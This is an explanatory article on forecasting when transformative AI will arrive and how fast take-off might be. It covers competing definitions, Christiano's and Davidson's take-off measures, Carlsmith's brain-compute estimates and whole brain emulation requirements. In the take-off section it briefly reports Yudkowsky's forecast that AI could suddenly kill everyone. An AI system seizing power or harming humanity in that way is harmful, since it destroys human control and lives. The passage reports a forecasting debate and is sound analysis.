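# When transformative AI will arrive, and whether it will come suddenly or gradually

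## What is being forecast, and what "sudden" means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters try to predict what year it will arrive and whether take-off will be gradual or sudden. Take-off is the last stretch of progress, in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human intellectual work to far exceeding humans at it. AI researchers, philosophers and grant-makers have argued over both questions for years, often misunderstanding one another because common terms such as "AGI" and "slow take-off" have several meanings each.

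### The target

The phrase "transformative AI" comes from the grant-making foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. He admitted that this leaves a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition that an AI system can meet in any of three ways. The first is to be able to do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing some technology that goes on to drive such a transition. The second is to be able to do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people. The third is to drive the transition directly, as very advanced surveillance or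 autonomous weapons might.

Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encounter the definition underestimate the size of the change it describes, perhaps because they have heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something far smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The shift that followed the first industrial revolution is much larger than any other on the charts, including those from the Black Death and both world wars.

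Other writers use the term more loosely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four published definitions and found all of them ambiguous. One covers any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which today's chatbots already satisfy. They propose distinguishing levels of change. Nuclear weapons permanently changed war and diplomacy but left most of economic life alone; electricity spread through nearly every industry; the agricultural and industrial revolutions changed the course of civilisation. Karnofsky means the last of these. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) attributes to him a definition that also requires the transition to take much less time than the earlier revolutions did. His 2016 wording has no such condition, and adding it partly settles by definition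 how sudden the transition will be.

Many forecasts instead concern artificial general intelligence (AGI) or high-level machine intelligence. AGI usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. In Tom Davidson's 2023 report on take-off for Open Philanthropy, AGI can also be many narrow systems working together, as long as they cover practically all cognitive tasks at the level of a human professional. High-level machine intelligence is the term used in surveys. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey, published in 2014, defined it as a system that could practise most human professions at least as well as an ordinary person. That definition covers only most professions, rather than every intellectual task, but professions include plumbing and nursing, which require physical work. Later surveys kept the term but defined it more strictly, so their forecasts are hard to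 interpret without knowing which definition they used.

An automated coder is an AI system that could do all of an AI company's programming without human programmers. This is a narrower capability than any of these, and a company could have such a system while the rest of the economy looked much as before. Forecasters care about it because programming is a large part of AI research.

Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a broader term than "AGI" or "high-level machine intelligence." Anything that counts as either of those would probably be transformative, but a system could be transformative without being either. For example, a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up science enormously and still be unable to do many things that people do.

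The time between these targets also has to be forecast. Davidson's best guess was three years between AI that could readily take over a fifth of the world's cognitive work and AI that could take over all of it, with a 20% chance of more than ten years. A forecaster who shares that guess and expects the first milestone in 2035 will give about 2038 for the second. Economic effects may take longer still. In Davidson's usage, AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would profit from reorganising their work around it and could finish doing so within a year if they made it a priority, but they might not do so. Someone forecasting a leap in economic growth has to allow time for organisations to make these changes, and will therefore give a later year than someone who has the same beliefs about the technology but is forecasting only what AI will be able to do.

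A forecast date also has a probability attached, which often goes unstated. The date is normally the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Müller and Bostrom instead asked their respondents for the years of 10%, 50% and 90% probability, which can be generations apart. In 2016, Karnofsky forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, so quoting him as predicting "transformative AI by 2036" seriously misrepresents his forecast.

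### Speed and smoothness

The speed of a take-off is how long it lasts in calendar time. Its smoothness depends on whether any single new system lands far above the earlier trend. Such a jump is a discontinuity, and its size is the number of years of progress, at the old rate, that arrive at once. Suppose some measure of ability has doubled every two years, and then overnight a new system scores 32 times as high as the last. That is five doublings, so this is a ten-year discontinuity.

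A take-off can have any combination of speed and smoothness. In a slow, smooth take-off, for example, AI picks up a few more kinds of office work each year for thirty years, and no release surprises anyone who has followed the charts of AI progress.

A fast and smooth takeoff is harder to picture. A commenter on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an example. Suppose the first transformative system takes an enormous amount of computation to create, and superintelligence takes only about three times as much. Companies that simply keep scaling up might then get from one to the other in a year, along a steep but continuous curve.

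The classic picture of transformative AI's arrival is fast and abrupt. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates it with a scenario in which a single missing insight turns pattern-matchers into real intelligence, with no stage in between.

The slow and abrupt case gets little attention, though nothing rules it out. A laboratory might happen to find a design that reasons as well as a good scientist, decades ahead of trend, but learn that each copy needs a whole data centre to run. It might then take thirty years for hardware to become cheap enough for such systems to outdo human researchers.

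None of this determines when a take-off begins. The same commenter expects a smooth, short take-off before 2029, and points out that someone who made the same prediction in 2000 would have been forecasting a short take-off far in the future.

### Three ways to time a take-off

People who argue for a "fast" or "slow" take-off often mean unexpected things by those terms. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* therefore catalogues the definitions in use, three of which matter most.

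In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures take-off from when a machine reaches human level to when it becomes superintelligent, meaning that its intellect greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, his slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days. These categories leave out take-offs that last weeks. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, use nearly the same start and end points. They call a take-off fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years or decades, so they would call a two-year take-off slow, while Bostrom would call it moderate.

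In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test for a slow take-off that doesn't require a definition of intelligence. A take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Even in a slow take-off, then, output would grow about six times as fast as its recent rate of around 3% before the first one-year doubling began. At 3%, output takes more than twenty years to double.

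Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, applied the same rule to estimates of past world output, looking for times when output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It probably also broke the rule between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. The records for that era are thin, but if they are roughly right, a fast take-off in Christiano's sense would be very rare but not unprecedented.

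Davidson measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. To count as able to automate a task, AI must have the skill to do it, and there must be enough computing power to run a copy for every worker replaced. Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. One lucky application, such as driving, could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be close to transforming the world. Twenty per cent corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion and workers receive about half of it. He starts earlier than Bostrom because he thinks the important disagreement is about the period before human level, when AI is still worse than people overall but already matters hugely. He concedes that nobody has a good way to count the share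 of tasks AI can do, and that the list of tasks changes as the economy does.

A hypothetical example shows how far the three can diverge. AI improves along a single path, and two economies adopt it at different rates.

| Year | Cognitive tasks AI could readily automate at start of year | Growth of world output, sluggish adoption | Growth of world output, quick adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3% | 3% |
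| 2 | 30% | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 40% | 4% | 10% |
| 4 | 55% | 4% | 15% |
| 5 | 70% | 5% | 20% |
| 6 | 85% | 6% | 25% |
| 7 | 100%; superintelligence four months later | 10% | 30% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Davidson's measure runs from the start of year 1 to the start of year 7, so the take-off lasts six years, twice his own best guess. Bostrom's measure starts only when Davidson's ends and gives four months, which is a moderate take-off. Christiano's test gives a different result for each economy, although the machines are identical in both columns. With sluggish adoption, output grows by only 27% over the four years before the explosive year, so the take-off is fast. With quick adoption, output more than doubles over those four years, so the take-off is slow.

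The sluggish column is close to a case that *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes, in which AI grows steadily from a tiny share of the economy and has no major effect on the total until just before it takes over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a fast take-off, makes a more extreme forecast in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange between the two. He expects growth to stay near 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, so the year of explosive growth would never appear in any statistics. Even if he is wrong, output depends on regulation and habit as well as technology, so a test based on output can miss a change in AI that happens faster than regulation and habits adjust.

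One commenter on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term* suggests dropping the labels "slow" and "fast", because one person may use "slow" to mean more than ten years and another to mean more than six months. A forecast can avoid most of this confusion with one extra line that gives a start point, an end point and the number of years between them.

### Why "slow" means more change, earlier

Christiano's "slow" has misled many readers. The same post's author long thought it meant a take-off that lasts longer in calendar time. Christiano happened to expect take-off to be both smoother and later, which added to the confusion.

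Both invented economies explode in year 8. Just before then, output is 2.7 times its starting level in the quick-adoption economy and 1.4 times in the sluggish one. The quick-adoption economy is the "slow" take-off, and AI has already transformed it while having much less effect on the "fast" one. This is what Christiano meant when he wrote that slow take-off gives AI "a larger impact on the world, sooner". He expects a slow take-off because he thinks somebody will build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI first, and that version will be nearly as useful.

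A gradual take-off might finish earlier than a sudden one. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes how early systems speed up AI research a little, better ones speed it up more, and the last ones do most of the work themselves. If useful AI arrives only in one late jump, researchers have to do nearly all the work leading up to it without that help.

Yudkowsky called Christiano's phrasing disingenuous. He said that people who believe in a slow take-off usually expect AI's large effects to come later, measured from the present, and "sooner" only relative to the day when superintelligence becomes possible. He is right that these opinions tend to go together, since someone who thinks AI must first spread through the whole economy will often name a later year. But Christiano's test concerns only the order of two doublings of output, so its result would be the same whether they came in the 2030s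 or the 2090s.

### Counting computation

Many forecasts of both date and speed are based on amounts of computation. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as a multiplication. A count of FLOP measures how much computation is done, while FLOP/s measures how many operations a machine does per second. Writers often confuse the two, which differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour.

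Training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs to create a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a huge body of data. Developers do this once per model. Running a copy of the finished model takes far less computation, but it continues for as long as the copy works. In an invented example, a cluster of chips that performs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s needs 10⁷ seconds, about four months, for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If one running copy then needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the same cluster can run ten thousand copies at once. The first AI able to do a scientist's job might therefore start out doing the work of ten thousand scientists. If a copy needed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the cluster could run only one, which would have little effect on the world.

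Better methods achieve more with each operation. Davidson accounts for this with "effective compute", the product of software quality, operations per dollar and dollars spent. If all three double, effective compute rises eightfold.

The numbers are so large that forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. From 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP is twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. In the fast and smooth example above, the commenter's figures were 3 × 10³³ FLOP for transformative AI and 10³⁴ for superintelligence, only half an order of magnitude apart.

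Dividing a gap in orders of magnitude by a yearly growth rate gives the number of years needed to close it. In Davidson's simplest calculation, which assumes that AI does not speed up its own development, the effective compute of the largest training run grows by about half an order of magnitude a year. His best guess is that going from AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them takes four orders of magnitude, which would take eight years at that rate. His own estimate is three years, in large part because it includes AI speeding up its own development. At the slower rate, a tenfold error in estimating the computation that human-level AI requires shifts its forecast date by two years. Estimates of the computation a human brain performs, the usual starting point, differ by much more than a factor of ten.

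## How much computing power it would take to match or emulate a human brain

Forecasters have long used the human brain to guess how much computing power a machine would need to do everything a human mind can do. They ask either how much computation it would take to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, by any method, or how much it would take to copy the way the brain performs them. For example, a pocket calculator needs very little computation to multiply better than any person, but modeling the neurons at work in someone doing long multiplication would take vastly more.

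A brain emulation is a model that copies a brain's internal workings at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. The report's example is a language model trained on a woman's diary. It could imitate her style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation of her brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

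The best-known early forecasts, by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, estimated when available hardware would be "equivalent" to the brain. Both men knew the obvious objection that hardware does nothing without software. Moravec still thought that computing power determined how fast AI advanced, and Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to the software problem. A less obvious problem is that "equivalent" has no clear meaning here, since a brain doesn't perform arithmetic operations the way a chip does.

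### Counting spikes

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), written for Open Philanthropy, draws on consultations with more than thirty experts and uses four methods of estimation. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when only one other bridge exists. A builder who counts the bricks in the old bridge learns how many are enough, but not the fewest that would work. If the old bridge is made of steel, the builder has to work out how many bricks would do the same job. Carlsmith's figures likewise estimate how much computation is enough, and the true minimum could be lower than all of them.

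Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts. Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's axon to its junctions with other neurons, called synapses, where it can release chemicals that affect whether the next neuron fires. Carlsmith assumes that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends. A model can then leave out most of the cell's chemistry, as long as it reproduces the signalling.

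The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, which is less often than many earlier estimates assumed. That gives between 10¹³ synaptic events a second (10¹⁴ synapses each receiving 0.1 spikes a second) and 10¹⁵ (10¹⁵ synapses each receiving one). A simple model of a spike's effect on the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP per event, but Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated. The total for synapses is therefore between 10¹³ FLOP/s (10¹³ events at 1 FLOP each) and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (10¹⁵ events at 100 FLOP each).

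The model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. The high end is enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the electric currents through a cell's membrane. He expects many computational neuroscientists would consider that much detail unnecessary.

The computing power needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody is sure which changes in the brain store what it learns. Various models of learning fit within the same range, and many of the processes involved are slow, so a computer would not have to update them often. Carlsmith still counts learning as a significant source of uncertainty. Brains also use other signals, including slower chemical messengers, local electric fields and activity in cells other than neurons. These may well be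 important to how a brain works, but he expects them to add little to the total because they are mostly slower, less precisely targeted or rarer than spikes.

The total could exceed 10¹⁷ if spikes carry information in their exact timing, because a model would then have to track them in finer time steps. A model might also need to update every synapse at regular intervals instead of only when a spike arrives. A thousand updates a second would by itself multiply the number of synaptic events by a thousand or more.

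The largest figure comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), who trained an artificial neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron. Carlsmith notes that their model could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, which is ten thousand times the highest per-neuron figure in his own range. This much computation was enough to imitate a neuron, but a smaller network or a better set of equations might also be enough.

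Other considerations suggest that less computing power would be enough. Neurons are noisy, and many of them behave alike, so it may be unnecessary to model every one. Engineers also don't face the constraints under which the brain evolved. It had to fit inside a skull, run on very little energy and grow from a limited genome, and evolution could never start again with a new design. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more persuasive than those for higher ones, though he notes that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is necessary.

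### Checks from the eye, physics and communication

Carlsmith's functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already roughly do, and scales up the computing power required to cover the whole brain. Moravec used the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. He assumed that it detects edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up his estimate by these ratios gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the brain.

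But the retina does much more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual output seem to need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that his mechanistic range is too low, because he is unsure how the networks would scale to the million or so cells that send signals from the eye, and suspects that they use far more computation than necessary.

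Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed would take the network about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith guesses that a network would need a hundred times as much computation, or 10¹² FLOP/s, to recognise images as well as a person. He also guesses that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, which is between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. His low and high cases widen the range to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

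He calls these inputs "very made-up", and the visual cortex does more than label pictures. The calculation is still a useful check on the mechanistic range. Getting a figure well above 10¹⁷ requires assuming both that matching human image recognition takes more than a thousand times the network's computation and that the brain does it with only 1% of the primary visual cortex, which is a small part of the visual system. Both could be true, but they are strong assumptions.

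AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes a similar but more confident conclusion, that machines running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s already exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. This conclusion is based on comparisons between narrow AI tasks and comparable tasks that the brain does.

The limit method is based on Landauer's principle in physics, under which erasing one bit of information always releases at least a certain tiny amount of heat. An ideal computer running on about 20 watts, as the brain does, could perform about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erased a single bit, about 10²¹ if it used 8-bit numbers, and about 10¹⁹ if its multiplication circuits were designed like today's. Matching the brain could in principle take more than this, because the brain may not perform anything like standard arithmetic operations, and in theory a computer can carry out arbitrarily complicated calculations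 while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed these limits. He relies partly on experts who were confident that the brain dissipates far more energy than the minimum for each useful step.

The fourth method is based on how fast the brain moves information. AI Impacts measured this in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit computer scientists use to rate how quickly a machine searches a large random network by following its links. If a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link, the brain runs at between 2 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. AI Impacts found a fairly steady ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS across eight leading supercomputers. Applying that ratio to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

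This estimate is not fully independent of the mechanistic method. AI Impacts' count of synaptic events falls within Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ a second. Its result is higher only because it allows more than 500 FLOP per event, while he allows 1 to 100, and the only basis for the larger allowance is that engineers happen to build supercomputers with that ratio. Paul Christiano's rough comparison leads to a lower estimate. He suggested that the brain's capacity for communication is no better than that of a single V100, an Nvidia graphics chip (GPU) that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

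Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed, so almost half of his probability could fall between those two figures. He is a philosopher by training and warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates. Still, the different methods would have to err in the same direction for the answer to be far above 10¹⁷, and the main evidence for such a high figure comes from networks that weren't designed to use computation efficiently.

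Carlsmith's central estimate was ten times the speed of a V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 when he wrote. Nvidia's later H100 chip reaches about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, so a single H100 matches his estimate. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus cluster with an initial 100,000 H100s. The table shows what such a cluster could run at full speed if arithmetic were the only constraint.

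| FLOP/s needed to match one brain | H100 chips per brain | Brains matched by 100,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.01 | 10,000,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 10 |
| 10²¹ | 1,000,000 | 0.1 |

None of these numbers includes the computation needed to train the software. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, which uses brain estimates to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, therefore focuses on the computation needed for training.

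### Copying the brain itself

The computing power needed to emulate a human brain depends mostly on how much biological detail the emulation has to include, and neuroscientists don't know how much that is. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the requirement at a series of levels of detail. Their figures run from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s. AI Impacts lists three levels from the middle of that range, with the earliest year in which Sandberg and Bostrom expected a supercomputer to be able to run each.

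| Level of detail | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Earliest supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires, and its effect on others | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
| Metabolome | The chemicals inside each neuron as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 |

Supercomputers did reach the first level in the 2020s. El Capitan exceeds it at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but the second level requires more than five thousand times that speed. At the most detailed extreme, scientists can simulate the individual atoms of an ion channel, one of the pores that let current into a neuron. These simulations typically cover billionths of a second or less, while the channel takes milliseconds to open. Zanichelli and colleagues think it unrealistic to model even one neuron this way for long enough to be useful.

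They worked out two scenarios of their own. In the simpler one, each neuron has a single voltage, which rises with incoming spikes and leaks back towards a resting level. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Simulating a neuron this way takes as little as 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond. In the "moderately complex" scenario, each neuron has five connected compartments, with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations running in each, and its synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use. This is probably enough detail to capture the computation in a neuron's branches.

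Neither scenario includes lasting changes in the synapses, so neither emulation could form new memories. An emulated person who forgot everything within seconds or minutes would be of limited use as a worker, so both totals are low for the purpose of forecasting transformative AI.

The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives overall requirements for emulating mouse and human brains. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, one of the report's lead authors, estimates how many GPUs simple models of the two brains would need.

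| Brain | Neurons | FLOP/s | Memory | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Within reach of one GPU | Fits on one GPU | One GPU |
| Mouse | 70 million | 5–10 × 10¹⁵ | 1–2 terabytes | About 20 GPUs |
| Human | 86 billion | About 10¹⁹ | 1,000–3,000 terabytes | About 20,000 GPUs |

The mouse figure conflicts with the full report, where a chart caption gives about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The most likely explanation is that the caption leaves out synapses. Its figure implies between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, whereas the human total implies more than 100 million. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a LessWrong post, attributes 98% of the human total for the more complex scenario, 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, to synapses. The remaining 2% is about 3 million FLOP/s per neuron, which fits the caption.

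The human total is also ten thousand times Carlsmith's central estimate. Most of that gap comes from how often the calculations are done. A standard brain simulation updates every neuron and synapse about ten thousand times per simulated second, whether or not anything has happened there. Carlsmith counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which by his figures is at most about once a second.

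Programmers can close part of the gap with event-driven models, which update a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this lowers the requirement by a few orders of magnitude. The saving shrinks in dense networks with many spikes, where tracking the events takes a lot of computation. The approach also doesn't help much with detailed neuron models, whose voltages change constantly. After accounting for these savings and the computation needed to model lasting changes in the synapses, the LessWrong post estimates that an emulation would require 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is only a few times the top of Carlsmith's range for matching the brain's performance.

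### Memory is scarcer than arithmetic

The computer has to keep the strength of every synapse in fast memory, including synapses that receive no spikes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of a human emulation would take 12,500 to 37,500 H100s, however fast they calculate. The LessWrong post gives a similar range, 10,000 to 40,000 chips for one emulation running at the speed of a living brain. This agreement deserves only modest weight, because an AI model drafted most of the appendix behind the post's figure and much of the data comes from Zanichelli and colleagues.

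Newer chips help somewhat. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, so four to seven of them could hold a simulated mouse brain, and between 3,500 and 10,500 could hold a human one. But the chips must also pass spikes to one another, and the connections between chips have improved much more slowly than the chips themselves. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of the connections between them 1.4-fold. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing speed. In 2004 the Japanese supercomputer Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory. El Capitan has about 540 times as much, but is more than 42,000 times as fast.

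Large brain simulations ran short of storage long ago. Carlsmith cites Eugene Izhikevich, who built one and reported that he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step.

For the same reason, the FLOP/s ratings of AI clusters overstate how well they could run an emulation. An H100 reaches 10¹⁵ FLOP/s only with circuits that multiply large blocks of numbers, which a brain simulation cannot use, according to the LessWrong post. Its ordinary circuits reach 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Without event-driven shortcuts, the more complex human scenario would then need about 200,000 H100s, twice as many as Colossus had at first. With the shortcuts, arithmetic would no longer be the main constraint, and one emulation would fit on less than half of the initial Colossus cluster.

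### What brain models have reproduced so far

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 GPUs. It simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of natural speed. The model wasn't a useful copy of anyone's brain. Schons explains that the team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan too coarse to show individual cells, taken of one author's brain, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The team demonstrated that a machine can carry out a calculation of this size, but did not establish whether the model thinks.

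A fruit-fly model from the University of California, Berkeley, also published in 2024, did better on a smaller problem. It used the wiring of a fly's roughly 140,000 neurons, which other scientists had spent five years mapping. When the researchers fed sugar signals to its taste neurons, activity spread through the network in patterns that reasonably matched recordings from living flies, and the model reproduced an act of feeding and grooming. The researchers had silenced most of the model's brain to keep it from interfering with the feeding response, and the model could not reproduce flight, learning or courtship.

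Modellers work with only parts of the mouse brain. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025), for example, describes a supercomputer model of the mouse cortex intended for "virtual experiments".

According to a LessWrong post, the most advanced simulation of a whole organism as of 2026 is BAAIWorm, a model of the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*. The model reproduces basic movement, but it cannot learn because its synapses never change, and it is not a copy of any individual worm.

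The worm C. elegans is the best evidence that something other than computing power is holding back emulation. It has only about 300 neurons, and scientists have had its full wiring diagram for nearly forty years. According to Schons, a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple digital neurons. Yet nobody has produced a faithful emulation of the worm.

Modellers lack data. Even a simple digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable numbers, and different settings can produce the same output, so a modeller needs detailed recordings to find the right settings. No one has yet recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once. The best recordings capture about half of a worm's neurons when it is held still, but less than a third when it crawls freely, partly because it twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

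*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* (2025), the report's summary, names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. It also says that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, could arrive within a decade. Mammals are much further off. The largest piece of human brain that scientists have imaged finely enough to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. They have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

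The conclusion that hardware is good enough assumes that something like the moderately complex scenario captures what matters in a brain. If a faithful emulation has to track chemistry inside each neuron, as at the roadmap's metabolome level, human emulation would need about 100,000 times the rated speed of the original Colossus, and hardware would be a barrier again. Modellers lack the recordings that would settle the question.

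### Hardware overhang, and which ingredient comes last

A hardware overhang exists when the world already has enough computing power for some kind of AI and lacks only the software. If someone then develops the software, its effect could be large at once, because existing machines could run many copies. The size of the overhang depends on the estimates above. The LessWrong post uses a forecast that the world's AI chips will equal about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Those chips could run about 40 million copies of a program that needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to match a human brain, but only about 40 copies if it needed 10²¹. People who disagree about how much computing power it takes to match a brain therefore also disagree about how sudden the effect of human-level software could be, even if they expect it at the same time.

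The overhang for emulations is much smaller than the first of those numbers. If each emulation needs 20,000 H100s, all the world's AI chips could run about 2,000 of them. Using 1% of the chips would add only 20 scientists, too few to transform the world however gifted they were.

An overhang also produces a jump only if the missing software is more or less complete and efficient from the start. Early versions of a program often waste computation. If the first program to match a human needed a thousand times as much computation as the best possible one, the number of copies would grow as programmers improved it, and the overhang would take years to use up. Some other arguments for a sudden jump don't involve spare hardware.

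Emulating a human brain requires a scan of a brain, a working model of how neurons behave and change, and a computer large enough to run the result. How suddenly emulation would arrive depends on which of the three is ready last.

If computing power were the last requirement to be met, brain emulation would arrive gradually. Laboratories would already have good scans and good neuron models, and would run them slowly on the largest machines they could get. If emulation required 10²² FLOP/s, a cluster rated at 10²⁰ could run one brain at a hundredth of natural speed at best. Chips that become three times faster every two years would close that gap in a little over eight years, but it would take nearly twenty if memory speed were the constraint. Meanwhile, everyone could watch the emulations get faster and cheaper.

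If scanning is the last of the required technologies to arrive, the number of human emulations could rise steeply from zero after the first complete scan, because anyone with the file and enough chips could make copies of that one person. The preparations would be hard to hide. The LessWrong post estimates that scanning a human brain within a year, by swelling the tissue with a gel so that its synapses are visible under ordinary microscopes, would take about 16,000 microscopes, 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers and $1–2 billion in microscope parts. Scientists would almost certainly scan a whole mouse brain first. Each additional person would need a separate scan, so the variety of emulations would grow slowly even if their number grew quickly.

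Brain emulation would arrive most abruptly if neuron models were the last piece to be developed. Brain scans and plenty of chips would already be available when a laboratory worked out the missing rules for how synapses change as a brain learns. In principle, that laboratory could go from no working emulations to hundreds in a few weeks, with little outward sign beforehand.

That case has a weakness, because scanning destroys the brain and scientists can't go back for details they missed. Until they know which details a neuron model needs, they can't be sure a scan has recorded them. Electron microscopes, for example, show the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry. If the successful model depended on a protein the scan had missed, the stored data would be useless and scanning would become the last step after all. Researchers would also try their neuron models on worms, flies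 and mice before people, and a convincing digital mouse would give the rest of the world some warning.

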